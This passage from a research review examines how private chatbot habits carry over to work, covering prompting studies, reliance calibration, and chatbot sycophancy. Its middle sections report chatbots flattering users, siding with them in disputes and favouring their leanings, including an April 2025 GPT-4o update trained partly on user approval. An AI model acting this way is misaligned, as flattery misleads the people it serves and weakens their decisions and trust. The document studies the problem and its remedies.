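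Better models still need the facts that a prompt leaves out. An agent with access to the company's files could open the order list itself, which would make up for much of the analyst's brevity. It would still need to learn that a purchase depends on the forecast, and the files might not mention the new kitchens.

### What experienced users do differently

For the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The data came from one week in February 2026. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces the averages:

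| Share of conversations | Newer users | Users of six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instructions with little back-and-forth | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Refining a task over several rounds | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Asking in order to learn or understand something | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Asking Claude to check the user's work | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Work use | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Successful conversations | 66.7% | 73.1% |

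Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users might hand over more of their tasks entirely. These figures point the other way.

Experienced users have a larger share of work conversations, but this cannot fully explain why they give fewer bare instructions. Even if no work conversation were a bare instruction and every other conversation were, 7.3 more work conversations in every hundred would lower the share of bare instructions by only 7.3 points, and the actual difference is 8.7 points.

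The kind of task may explain the rest. Experienced users were especially common among people revising manuscripts or raising money for a startup, while newer users were more likely to check sports scores or ask for haikus. Almost anyone would ask for a sports score in one short message. In its main analysis, Anthropic controlled for the task when comparing success but not when comparing prompting styles, so it is unclear how differently the two groups would prompt for the same task.

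The difference in success was about 5 percentage points in Anthropic's simplest regression, a little less than the table suggests. It fell to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, and was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the use was for work. Most of the gap therefore remained, equal to roughly one more successful conversation in every 25 to 33.

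"Successful" here means that Claude judged the conversation a success. This is a poor measure of the failure that matters most for the forecast. If the analyst asks whether the forecast looks right, gets a confident yes and says thanks, Claude may well count that as a success even if the forecast is wrong.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* concludes that people get better results from AI with practice. That may be true, but Anthropic compared different people in the same week rather than following the same people as they gained experience. Early users may have been more skilled from the start, for example because many were programmers. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had also just brought in many first-time users, which may have widened the gap between new and experienced users. Anthropic got similar results with other definitions of an experienced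 user, but any cut-off still compares early adopters with late ones.

People who stop using Claude are another problem, because their leaving could create the whole gap even if nobody learned anything. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 55%, and none of them improves. Their average success rate is 67.5%. Over the next six months, 100 of the more successful users and 300 of the less successful ones leave. If the remaining 600 all chat equally often, their average is 71.7%, about 4 points above the original average.

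Comparing people on the same task would not remove this gap if both halves used Claude for the same things. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and expects to separate learning from dropout better as it collects more data.

Even if practice explained the gap, it could have happened at work. Researchers could learn more by following people who at first use Claude only privately, then comparing their first work conversations with those of people who had never used a chatbot. They could also check whether users who prompted tersely at home did so at work. Temperament could still explain some of the similarity, but dropout would be easier to measure.

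### The same people over time

*How People Use ChatGPT* follows individuals over time. Its 1,252 participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories, and 449 had used it long enough to compare their first three active months with their last three. The two periods were typically 20 months apart.

A language model sorted the conversations into three main types. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "Doing" means having ChatGPT carry out a task, and "Expressing" means sharing feelings, statements or reflections. The share of Expressing conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points overall and increased for 81% of users, while Asking fell by 10.6 points and Doing by 3.0. As in Anthropic's data, there is no sign that people hand over more tasks as they gain experience.

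However, the Expressing label is unreliable. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and found that only 35% of the conversations the model had classed as Expressing belonged there. Many of the others were ordinary requests that included personal background. For instance, one user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does.

This confusion suggests that part of the increase came from people explaining their situation before making a request, which would be a useful habit at work. It also means that the 13.7 points are not a precise measure of either emotional disclosure or fuller prompting.

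The study can't separate what users learned from changes in ChatGPT, which became more conversational over the same years. A comparison of people who started at different times suggests that individual experience was the smaller influence. If experience alone had driven the change of 13.7 points in 20 months, people who started a year earlier should have been about 8 points ahead. But the share of Expressing differed by an average of only 2.7 points between people who started in 2022–23 and those who started in 2024, and the two groups' shares moved almost exactly in parallel. Newer users seem to have adopted the more personal style about as fast as earlier users, perhaps because ChatGPT encouraged it or because they had heard how others used ChatGPT.

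The results also combine private and work conversations, and only about a fifth of the conversations in the study were for work. They don't show whether people who began to explain more about their health or families also began to explain more about their jobs.

Some kinds of background don't help with analysis, either. Someone used to confiding in a chatbot might write that the forecast took all weekend and that the boss already likes the number. That prompt is longer than "Does this look right?", but it still leaves out the hotel order and adds pressure to agree.

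### How people learn to prompt at work

People may replace habits from private use once they start using AI at work. Xia and colleagues asked 19 knowledge workers, including accountants, software engineers and marketing staff, how they had learned to use generative AI. The workers learned from coworkers what AI could do, but they learned how to instruct it mostly through trial and error. A software architect heard in a weekly meeting that others used Microsoft's Copilot to write tests for their code, which had not occurred to him. After getting unwanted results, a copywriter learned that he had to state what he did not want as well as what he did.

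One data analyst said she was at first impressed by how fast ChatGPT produced spreadsheet formulas and assumed they were right, but some turned out to be wrong. She now decides what the result should look like before she asks, then questions the answer and keeps prompting until the result matches. Her experience suggests that work can correct a habit of accepting the first answer, at least when mistakes show up quickly, as they often do in formulas.

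Colleagues could speed up this learning by showing one another their prompts, but several interviewees kept quiet about their AI use. Some feared that others would look down on it. Some also removed typical signs of AI from their texts to improve the quality, and a few took pride in doing this well. One man fixed a colleague's Excel formula with AI but didn't tell her he had used it, so she thought he was a genius and didn't learn how to ask AI for such a formula herself.

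Where people hide their AI use, a new employee has few examples to copy and probably relies more on whatever worked at home. This is an inference from the interviews, because Xia and colleagues deliberately recruited people who used AI mainly for work and did not examine what they had learned from private use. The study also had only 19 interviewees, too few to show how common these experiences are.

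### Does private practice help or harm?

Private practice could help because some private tasks resemble professional ones. Among the conversations in which Claude produced a plan or strategy, 49% were personal and 44% were for work, according to Anthropic's June report. Someone planning a family trip may get an itinerary with too much walking for a grandparent and learn to mention such limits at the start. The same habit applies to a forecast at work, where the details to mention are unusual orders and uncertain growth. Even people who only ask simple questions at home learn that they can attach a file or reject an answer and ask again.

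The habit of asking short questions with little context could do harm if it carries over to work. Most private questions get acceptable answers this way, so a person who has asked hundreds of them has had little reason to change. At work, they may type the same kind of question without considering what the chatbot would need to know. The answer will probably be fluent enough that they don't notice what was missing.

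An experiment could show which effect is stronger. Researchers could teach a random half of the participants to give a chatbot the relevant background on their travel plans and ask it for objections. Everyone would then review forecasts with the same chatbot, without a reminder of the lesson. If the trained group attached the order list more often, they would have learned a general skill. If they only wrote longer messages, they would have copied the form of a good prompt without supplying the information the task requires. None of the studies above trained people in one domain and tested them in another.

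The evidence so far leans slightly towards the view that private practice with chatbots helps people prompt at work. Experienced Claude users give fewer bare instructions and succeed a little more often, and the ChatGPT histories show no drift towards handing over tasks. Dropout, differences between early and late users, and changes in the products could explain much of this, so any benefit of private practice may be small, and it is likely to be uneven. An analyst with a year of private use is probably more willing to ask a follow-up question than someone who has never used a chatbot, but they still need to know the wholesale business to realise that the order list belongs in the prompt.

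## Do people come to expect agreement, and does it distort analysis?

Chatbots tend to give the answer a user seems to want. A few weeks of such agreement in private conversations can make people slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people. It is less clear whether agreement also distorts decisions. In an experiment with 30 kinds of decision, people who consulted a flattering chatbot ended up less attached to their first idea than people who didn't consult a chatbot.

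### Why chatbots agree so readily

In the last stage of training, developers have a chatbot write many answers, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several things, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. People often like agreement, so the score also rewards some flattery.

Giving user approval more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total and accuracy the rest, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.74, but if approval makes up half, the flattering answer does, by 0.80 to 0.75.

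OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

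Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to GPT‑4o made the model seem slightly off, but the ordinary users who tried it in a small test liked it, and OpenAI decided to release it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

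In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested until the company restored the old model for paying customers. The protests suggest that people can grow attached to a chatbot's manner. They are weak evidence that people had come to expect agreement, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version of GPT-4o. The protesters may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or relied on prompts that worked well with it.

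Users also seem to distinguish between kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read chatbot conversations and rated the chatbots' behaviour. Their ratings separated uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. People tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, and their views of uncritical agreement were mixed. Someone who misses a chatbot's enthusiasm therefore may not miss its obsequiousness.

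A direct choice between chatbots is better evidence of what people want. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The affirming chatbot was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with. People who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their preferred chatbot had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

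### Flattery in private disputes

People can easily get used to agreement when they ask a chatbot about personal conflicts, because it gets only one side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In every post they chose, the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

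The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified or to one instructed to treat it as unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, people with the affirming chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

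In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people trusted the affirming chatbot more. They rated its competence and reliability 8% higher and its moral character 9% higher, and were 13% more willing to ask it similar questions in future. Participants described the affirming and critical chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. Many apparently didn't recognise the affirming chatbot's agreement as flattery, which would make it hard to correct for.

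In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. The label made no detectable difference to how strongly an affirming reply influenced them.

These experiments show that a chatbot's verdict can sway people's view of a dispute, but they don't show that ordinary chatbots make people more self-righteous than they would otherwise be. The comparison chatbot in the live conversations had instructions to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and no group went without a chatbot. Some or all of the difference between the groups could therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

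### Do expectations spread to other people?

Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot as their main comparison, which avoids this problem. In five studies with 3,075 participants in total, they tested whether affirmation from a chatbot changes how people see their friends, partners and relatives. This is the closest test so far of whether people carry an expectation of agreement from one setting to another.

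In the first study, people said they wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when participants in the second study discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, the affirming version provided more of both than the neutral one, though its practical advice seemed no better.

The third study tested whether this affected people's next conversation. After talking to the affirming chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a confidant of their choice understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both differences were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

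For the longest study, the researchers recruited 1,400 Americans who resembled the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group that only completed surveys at the start and end. Each person in the chatbot groups was supposed to have 12 conversations over three weeks, and 84% completed them all.

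Participants chose from 16 personal topics that involved questionable behaviour, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so uncritical approval could do real harm. The chatbots remembered nothing from earlier sessions. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one had these effects:

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | −0.19 | Yes |
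| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above the people one knows | +0.11 | No |

Satisfaction averaged 5.70 on a seven-point scale in the group with the neutral chatbot and 5.51 in the other group. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect.

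The preference for human advice shrank early and stayed smaller for all three weeks. People also felt increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot. However, they were no more certain of their views after talking to it than people who used the neutral chatbot were. Affirmation seems to have affected people's feelings about the source of advice more than their confidence in their own judgement.

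The contrast between the AI and other people may explain part of the fall in satisfaction. People felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 points with the affirming one. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction, although they did not vary the gap independently.

The researchers tested whether the affirming chatbot might instead have turned people against those they had quarrelled with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one affirming conversation did not make people blame the other person more, although twelve conversations might.

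The difference in how understood people felt by others was small enough to be due to chance. If three weeks of affirmation had raised their standards for everyone, they should have felt less understood. The drop in satisfaction was an exploratory result, so it needs repeating. Still, the experiment randomised weeks of private chatbot use and found effects outside the chatbot, which makes it better evidence that chatbot use affects people elsewhere than any comparison of heavy and light users.

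The study didn't ask about colleagues, so applying its findings to the office is a further inference, and people may want something different from a reviewer than from a friend. If the effects do carry over, the kitchenware analyst may start to find a colleague who asks which customers will order again harder to deal with than a chatbot that calls the forecast solid. The analyst might then consult that colleague less often, and lose the advice of perhaps the only person who remembers the hotel's new kitchens.

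### Thirty decisions with a flattering adviser

People can feel understood without making worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested decisions directly with 1,510 American adults. Each participant completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing $1,000 between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or choosing how much money to give to a stranger. Most tasks could affect the participant's pay.

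Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to give their final answer at once, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk first to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and a typical conversation lasted three minutes. The researchers supplied an opening message that mentioned the participant's leaning, and most participants sent it unchanged.

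The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the participant's leaning. The difference was 59 points for the chatbot with the extra instruction.

To find out whether this entrenched people, the researchers compared those who had leaned in opposite directions on the same task. They calculated:

change in the gap = effect on the answers of people leaning high − effect on the answers of people leaning low

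The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the answers of people leaning high and people leaning low by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chatbot. It lowered the first group's answers by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.103.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
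| Gap between the groups' answers, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change in error on tasks with a correct answer | – | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Change in certainty on the other tasks | – | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The fall of 0.22 is probably a little too large. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so random switching would also bring the groups closer together. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices on these tasks, the fall was 0.14 standard deviations. That is still clear evidence of convergence, and the estimates were in the same direction in 25 of the 30 tasks.

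Most experts had expected the opposite. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart. They had just been asked about sycophancy in the same survey, which may have made them think more about its dangers.

The more flattering chatbot removed nearly all of the convergence, leaving people's answers about as far apart as if they had not used a chatbot. It also made people surer that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured, and it may have improved accuracy less. In a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks, it reduced error by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

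In professional work, this unearned confidence may matter as much as the answers. An analyst who sends the same forecast with more conviction may persuade the purchasing manager not to double-check it.

The ordinary chatbot probably helped because it supplied information along with its praise. Opposed groups moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts, raised a larger share of opposing arguments, or mentioned a number near the correct answer. Conversation length made no detectable difference, so extra time to think does not seem to explain the result. These are correlations, since the researchers did not control what came up in each conversation.

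Participants rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is consistent with the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a majority chose an affirming chatbot, because the alternatives in that study were neutral and challenging. People may like roughly the amount of agreement that current products provide.

### How people could allow for flattery

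Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and subtract it. In their model, a chatbot has an honest estimate of the right answer but shifts what it reports towards the user's leaning:

reported estimate = honest estimate + *d* × flattery

Here *d* is +1 for someone leaning high and −1 for someone leaning low. The user subtracts the flattery they expect and then averages the result with their own view, giving the chatbot's estimate a weight of *w*. The gap between two people with opposite leanings changes by:

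*w* × [2 × (actual flattery − expected flattery) − original gap]

If flattery is exactly as strong as people expect, the first term disappears and the gap shrinks by *w* times its original size, however strong the flattery is. If flattery is stronger than they expect, people mistake some of it for evidence and converge less, and in principle they could move apart.

The results fit this pattern if people were used to about as much flattery as the ordinary chatbot offered. The measured reduction of 0.22 in a gap of 1.03 would then mean that people gave the chatbot's advice about 21% weight.

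The model also predicts that people who underestimate flattery will converge less. Conlon and Schwardmann see support for this in a comparison of frequent and less frequent AI users. Among participants who used AI at least weekly outside the experiment, opposed groups moved 0.26 standard deviations closer after talking to the ordinary chatbot, compared with 0.10 among those who used it less often.

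But with the more flattering chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.03 in both groups, which complicates this explanation. If weekly users simply expected more flattery, they should have coped better with that chatbot too. Weekly users may instead give a chatbot's advice more weight, which is a larger *w* in the formula. A larger *w* increases convergence at ordinary levels of flattery, but makes little difference once extra flattery has cancelled most of the convergence. Weekly users did find the conversations more useful, so this explanation is at least as plausible.

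Another comparison better supports the idea that people discount a chatbot's praise, and it bears more directly on private use. Among the 834 participants who used AI for personal advice, the more flattering chatbot still brought opposed groups closer by 0.11 standard deviations. Among the other 676, the gap grew by 0.07, though this could be due to chance. The difference between the two results was larger than chance would usually produce, so people who ask chatbots for personal advice may have learned to take praise less seriously. But the researchers compared several kinds of users, so one such result could still be a coincidence.

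### Moving between flattering and candid chatbots

If people learn to discount flattery, they could run into trouble when they switch assistants. No experiment described here tested this, so what follows is inferred from the model.

Suppose the analyst forecasts sales of 10,000 pans for the autumn, hopes for a high number, and gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of 20%. A flattering chatbot adds 1,000 pans to its honest estimate, and a candid one adds nothing. The analyst's final forecast then depends on both the chatbot and what the analyst is used to:

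| What the analyst is used to | Chatbot at work | Final forecast if the honest estimate is 8,000 | Final forecast if the honest estimate is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Flattering | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Flattery | Candid | 9,400 | 9,800 |
| Candour | Flattering | 9,800 | 10,200 |
| Candour | Candid | 9,600 | 10,000 |

In the second row, the analyst has moved from a flattering chatbot in private use to a candid one at work. When the candid chatbot agrees that 10,000 is right, the analyst assumes the agreement is flattery, takes the real estimate to be 9,000 and cuts a sound forecast by 200 pans. When it disagrees, the analyst assumes the criticism has been softened and overcorrects.

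The third row shows the reverse move. An analyst who is used to candour takes the extra 1,000 pans as information and forecasts 200 more pans than with a candid chatbot. The errors are equal in size because the model is symmetric, but their costs may differ, since too few pans means lost sales and too many means unsold stock.

The difference between a flattering chatbot and a candid one is clearer when the analyst only wants a verdict, as with "Does this look right?" Suppose 70 of 100 forecasts are sound. A flattering chatbot approves 95% of the sound forecasts and 80% of the flawed ones, so about 27% of the forecasts it approves are flawed. A candid chatbot approves 90% of the sound forecasts and 30% of the flawed ones, so 12.5% of the forecasts it approves are flawed.

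An analyst who switches from the flattering chatbot to the candid one, but still discounts approval as heavily as before, will check approved forecasts more than necessary, which mostly wastes time. Switching the other way is more dangerous for an employer, at least until the analyst learns how often the new chatbot approves flawed forecasts. Before then, the analyst will expect about one in eight approved forecasts to be flawed, when the actual rate is more than one in four.

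In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy too little, even with immediate feedback. Users may be even slower to learn how candid a chatbot is, because they rarely see an honest estimate to compare with the flattering one.

An analyst who is used to affirmation might also find a candid office assistant cold and go back to a personal chatbot account, instead of correcting for the change in manner. People's preference for affirming chatbots makes this plausible, but that preference was found in conversations about personal situations, and people may welcome bluntness about a spreadsheet.

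### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The studies of private dilemmas make flattery look harmful, while the study of decisions makes advice from a flattering chatbot look useful. Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers compared:

| | Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One real conflict | Personal dilemmas | Thirty kinds of decision |
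| Main comparison | A chatbot told to treat the person as wrong | A neutral chatbot | No chatbot |
| Exposure | One conversation of eight rounds | Twelve conversations | About three minutes per task |
| Main outcomes | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | Preferred source of advice, social satisfaction | Final choices, accuracy |

In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the ordinary chatbot brought opposed groups closer together than using no chatbot did, while the more flattering one had little effect on the gap. The more flattering chatbot left the groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. Without the no-chatbot group, Conlon and Schwardmann might have concluded from this difference that flattery entrenches people.

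The subject probably matters too. In many of the decision tasks, the chatbot could offer a calculation or a fact that the participant had overlooked. In a private quarrel, it has only what the user chooses to tell it, and the user's opinion of themselves is at stake. In the decision experiment, convergence was weaker on tasks with a moral element than on the others (0.07 compared with 0.16), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

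The two lines of evidence also concern different outcomes, so both could be right. A person can discount praise when choosing a number and still enjoy it. They may then prefer the chatbot that gives it and find other people less satisfying. This would fit the three-week study, in which people felt increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot without becoming more certain of their views.

The evidence on how habit affects decisions is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly chose who would use an affirming chatbot for three weeks, so temperament cannot explain the differences between their groups. Conlon and Schwardmann randomised the chatbot for each task, but not how often people had used AI before the experiment. People who judge advice well may use chatbots more because they get more out of them, and people misled by flattery may have stopped using them. Either would make weekly users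 look better at handling a flattering chatbot, even if they had learned nothing from experience.

The experiment shows little sign of such learning, since the ordinary chatbot had about the same effect in the first five tasks as in the last five. Participants may have known what to expect from the start, or an hour may be too short to learn it.

### Flattery in professional tasks

Sycophancy also occurs outside personal matters. Rehani and colleagues describe earlier research in which models gave way to users' mistaken objections, or adopted their false assumptions, on subjects such as medical advice and mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bo and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models mislead novices in problem-solving tasks. Novices may be especially easy to mislead because they can't tell whether a suggestion is good or merely agrees with them.

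Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including the leading consumer models of September 2026, and every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This tendency showed no clear trend since 2024. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of the others, so the experiment's results don't depend on an unusually candid model.

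In the experiment's task closest to the kitchenware forecast, participants had to predict the next year's earnings of a company whose earnings had risen from $50,000 to $75,000 in a year. Under the instructions, future growth would be 20% of the company's recent growth of $25,000 plus 80% of a market trend of $5,000. That gives growth of $9,000 and earnings of $84,000. Someone who answered $100,000 would be assuming that last year's growth would repeat, much as the analyst assumes that the hotel chain will order another 4,000 pans.

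This task was one of seven with a correct answer, and the ordinary chatbot reduced errors across the seven as a whole. That result is encouraging for analysis, but the participants were members of the public, and each task came with all the information needed to solve it, which they could give to the chatbot. The kitchenware analyst, by contrast, pasted in the forecast without the order list.

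## What helps people adjust their reliance to the task?

Telling people where an AI tends to fail seems to help more than warning them that it sometimes fails. Several other measures make people reject more of an AI's wrong answers, but may also make them reject more of the right ones. Most of the experiments lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether a measure can undo habits from years of private use.

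### Information about where the AI fails

Someone who carries trust over from private use has no separate estimate of how accurate the chatbot is at their current task. Biswas and colleagues suggest that interfaces could provide one through a reliability indicator for each kind of task, a running record of verified answers, or a few representative examples before a new task. They did not test these ideas. A company would have to check which answers were right. Even then, a short record is weak evidence, since a chatbot that got eight of ten forecast reviews right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

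Describing an AI's typical failures to users may be more practical. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and singles out one by Cabrera and colleagues, in which such descriptions helped people catch AI errors in three domains.

An earlier attempt to teach people a language model's weaknesses did not make them more accurate when they worked with it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that this was partly because of how the teaching was tested, since someone can rightly ignore the AI and still not know the answer. They asked 20 people to predict whether GPT-3.5 would get each of 20 questions right, before and after learning about its failures. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

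The training also misled people about some subjects. Their accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit. Everyone saw the same questions twice and the study had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide which failures are worth teaching:

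coverage = the AI's errors on this kind of case / all its errors

error ratio = the AI's errors on this kind of case / its correct answers on this kind of case

For an invented example, suppose the wholesaler's chatbot reviews 1,000 forecasts a year, and 200 of them depend heavily on one customer. These 200 contain 60% of the chatbot's errors, so the coverage is 60%. As in the earlier example, a check costs $20 and catches 95% of errors, and an error that gets through costs $1,000. The yearly cost of checks and missed errors is then:

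| Chatbot's accuracy | Check nothing | Check all 1,000 | Check only the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $25,000 | $47,000 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $20,500 | $8,300 |

At 90% accuracy, the chatbot gets 5% of the other 800 forecasts wrong, so checking them is worth the cost. At 99%, it gets only 0.5% of them wrong, and a $20 check isn't worth it because it saves $4.75 on average. Knowing the pattern is therefore most useful when the chatbot is good. At 99% accuracy, the error ratio among the 200 is about 0.03, below the cut-off of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used. They point out, however, that a lower cut-off may be needed for the rare failures of accurate models.

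### Warnings and stated confidence

A general warning also targets trust and is the easiest measure to add, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had better results with a reminder to verify AI advice and adapt it to the problem. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answers. One group saw plain advice, a second saw it with the reminder, a third saw it with the model's low-confidence words in red, and a fourth read an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

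When people's first answers differed from the advice, they responded as follows:

| Form of advice | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words in red | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

The increases in rejected correct advice could be due to chance. If they are real, and rejecting correct advice is as harmful as following wrong advice, highlighting would do more harm than good once the advice was right in more than about 56% of disagreements. For implied answers, the threshold would be about 70%. Current models may well exceed both thresholds on routine work, so a measure that appears to help when half the advice is wrong could make their users worse off.

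Of the three additions, only the reminder clearly improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice, but not when people estimated the number of objects in pictures. None of the three detectably improved final accuracy on either task. All three made the advice seem less helpful, and implied answers also took much longer to use. Each person answered only four questions, so the reminder may work less well once people have seen it many times.

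A chatbot could instead state its confidence in each answer. This can help only if the stated confidence is higher when the answer is right. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that models lose calibration when they express their uncertainty. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to possible answers matched their accuracy best, while the confidence they stated as a number matched it worst.

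That may be why displays of uncertainty have had little effect in recent experiments. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered 65.7% of difficult medical questions correctly without a display of uncertainty and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, depending on which of three versions they saw. These differences could be due to chance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved accuracy, so better-calibrated statements might still help.

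Explanations had a much larger effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). People who saw a model's predictions for law school admission questions got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. With written explanations from a language model, accuracy rose to 72.5%, well above the model's own 60%. Even so, when the model was wrong, people answered correctly less than half the time.

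Explanations can also mislead. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. One possible reason for the different results is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the explanation. The analyst's forecast lacks that information, so a link to the hotel chain's line in the order list would help more. The analyst would still have to open the link, because citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

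### Answering before the AI does

People who form their own view before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with, which could counter both misplaced trust and the habit of looking for agreement. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach on decisions about nutrition, along with other "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that make people think before accepting advice. These steps reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people disliked the most effective ones.

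Answering first is not enough by itself. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing the advice, but those given plain advice still accepted it in 56% of the cases where it was wrong and contradicted their answer. The experiment can't show how much answering first helped, because no group saw the advice before answering. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing steps can make automation bias worse.

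Another kind of forcing step has people examine the AI's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to pick out the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

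People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors. They overlooked significantly fewer than people who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than people who did neither exercise. They reported no more mental effort overall. Participants rated doing both exercises most helpful for giving feedback, although it didn't produce the best results.

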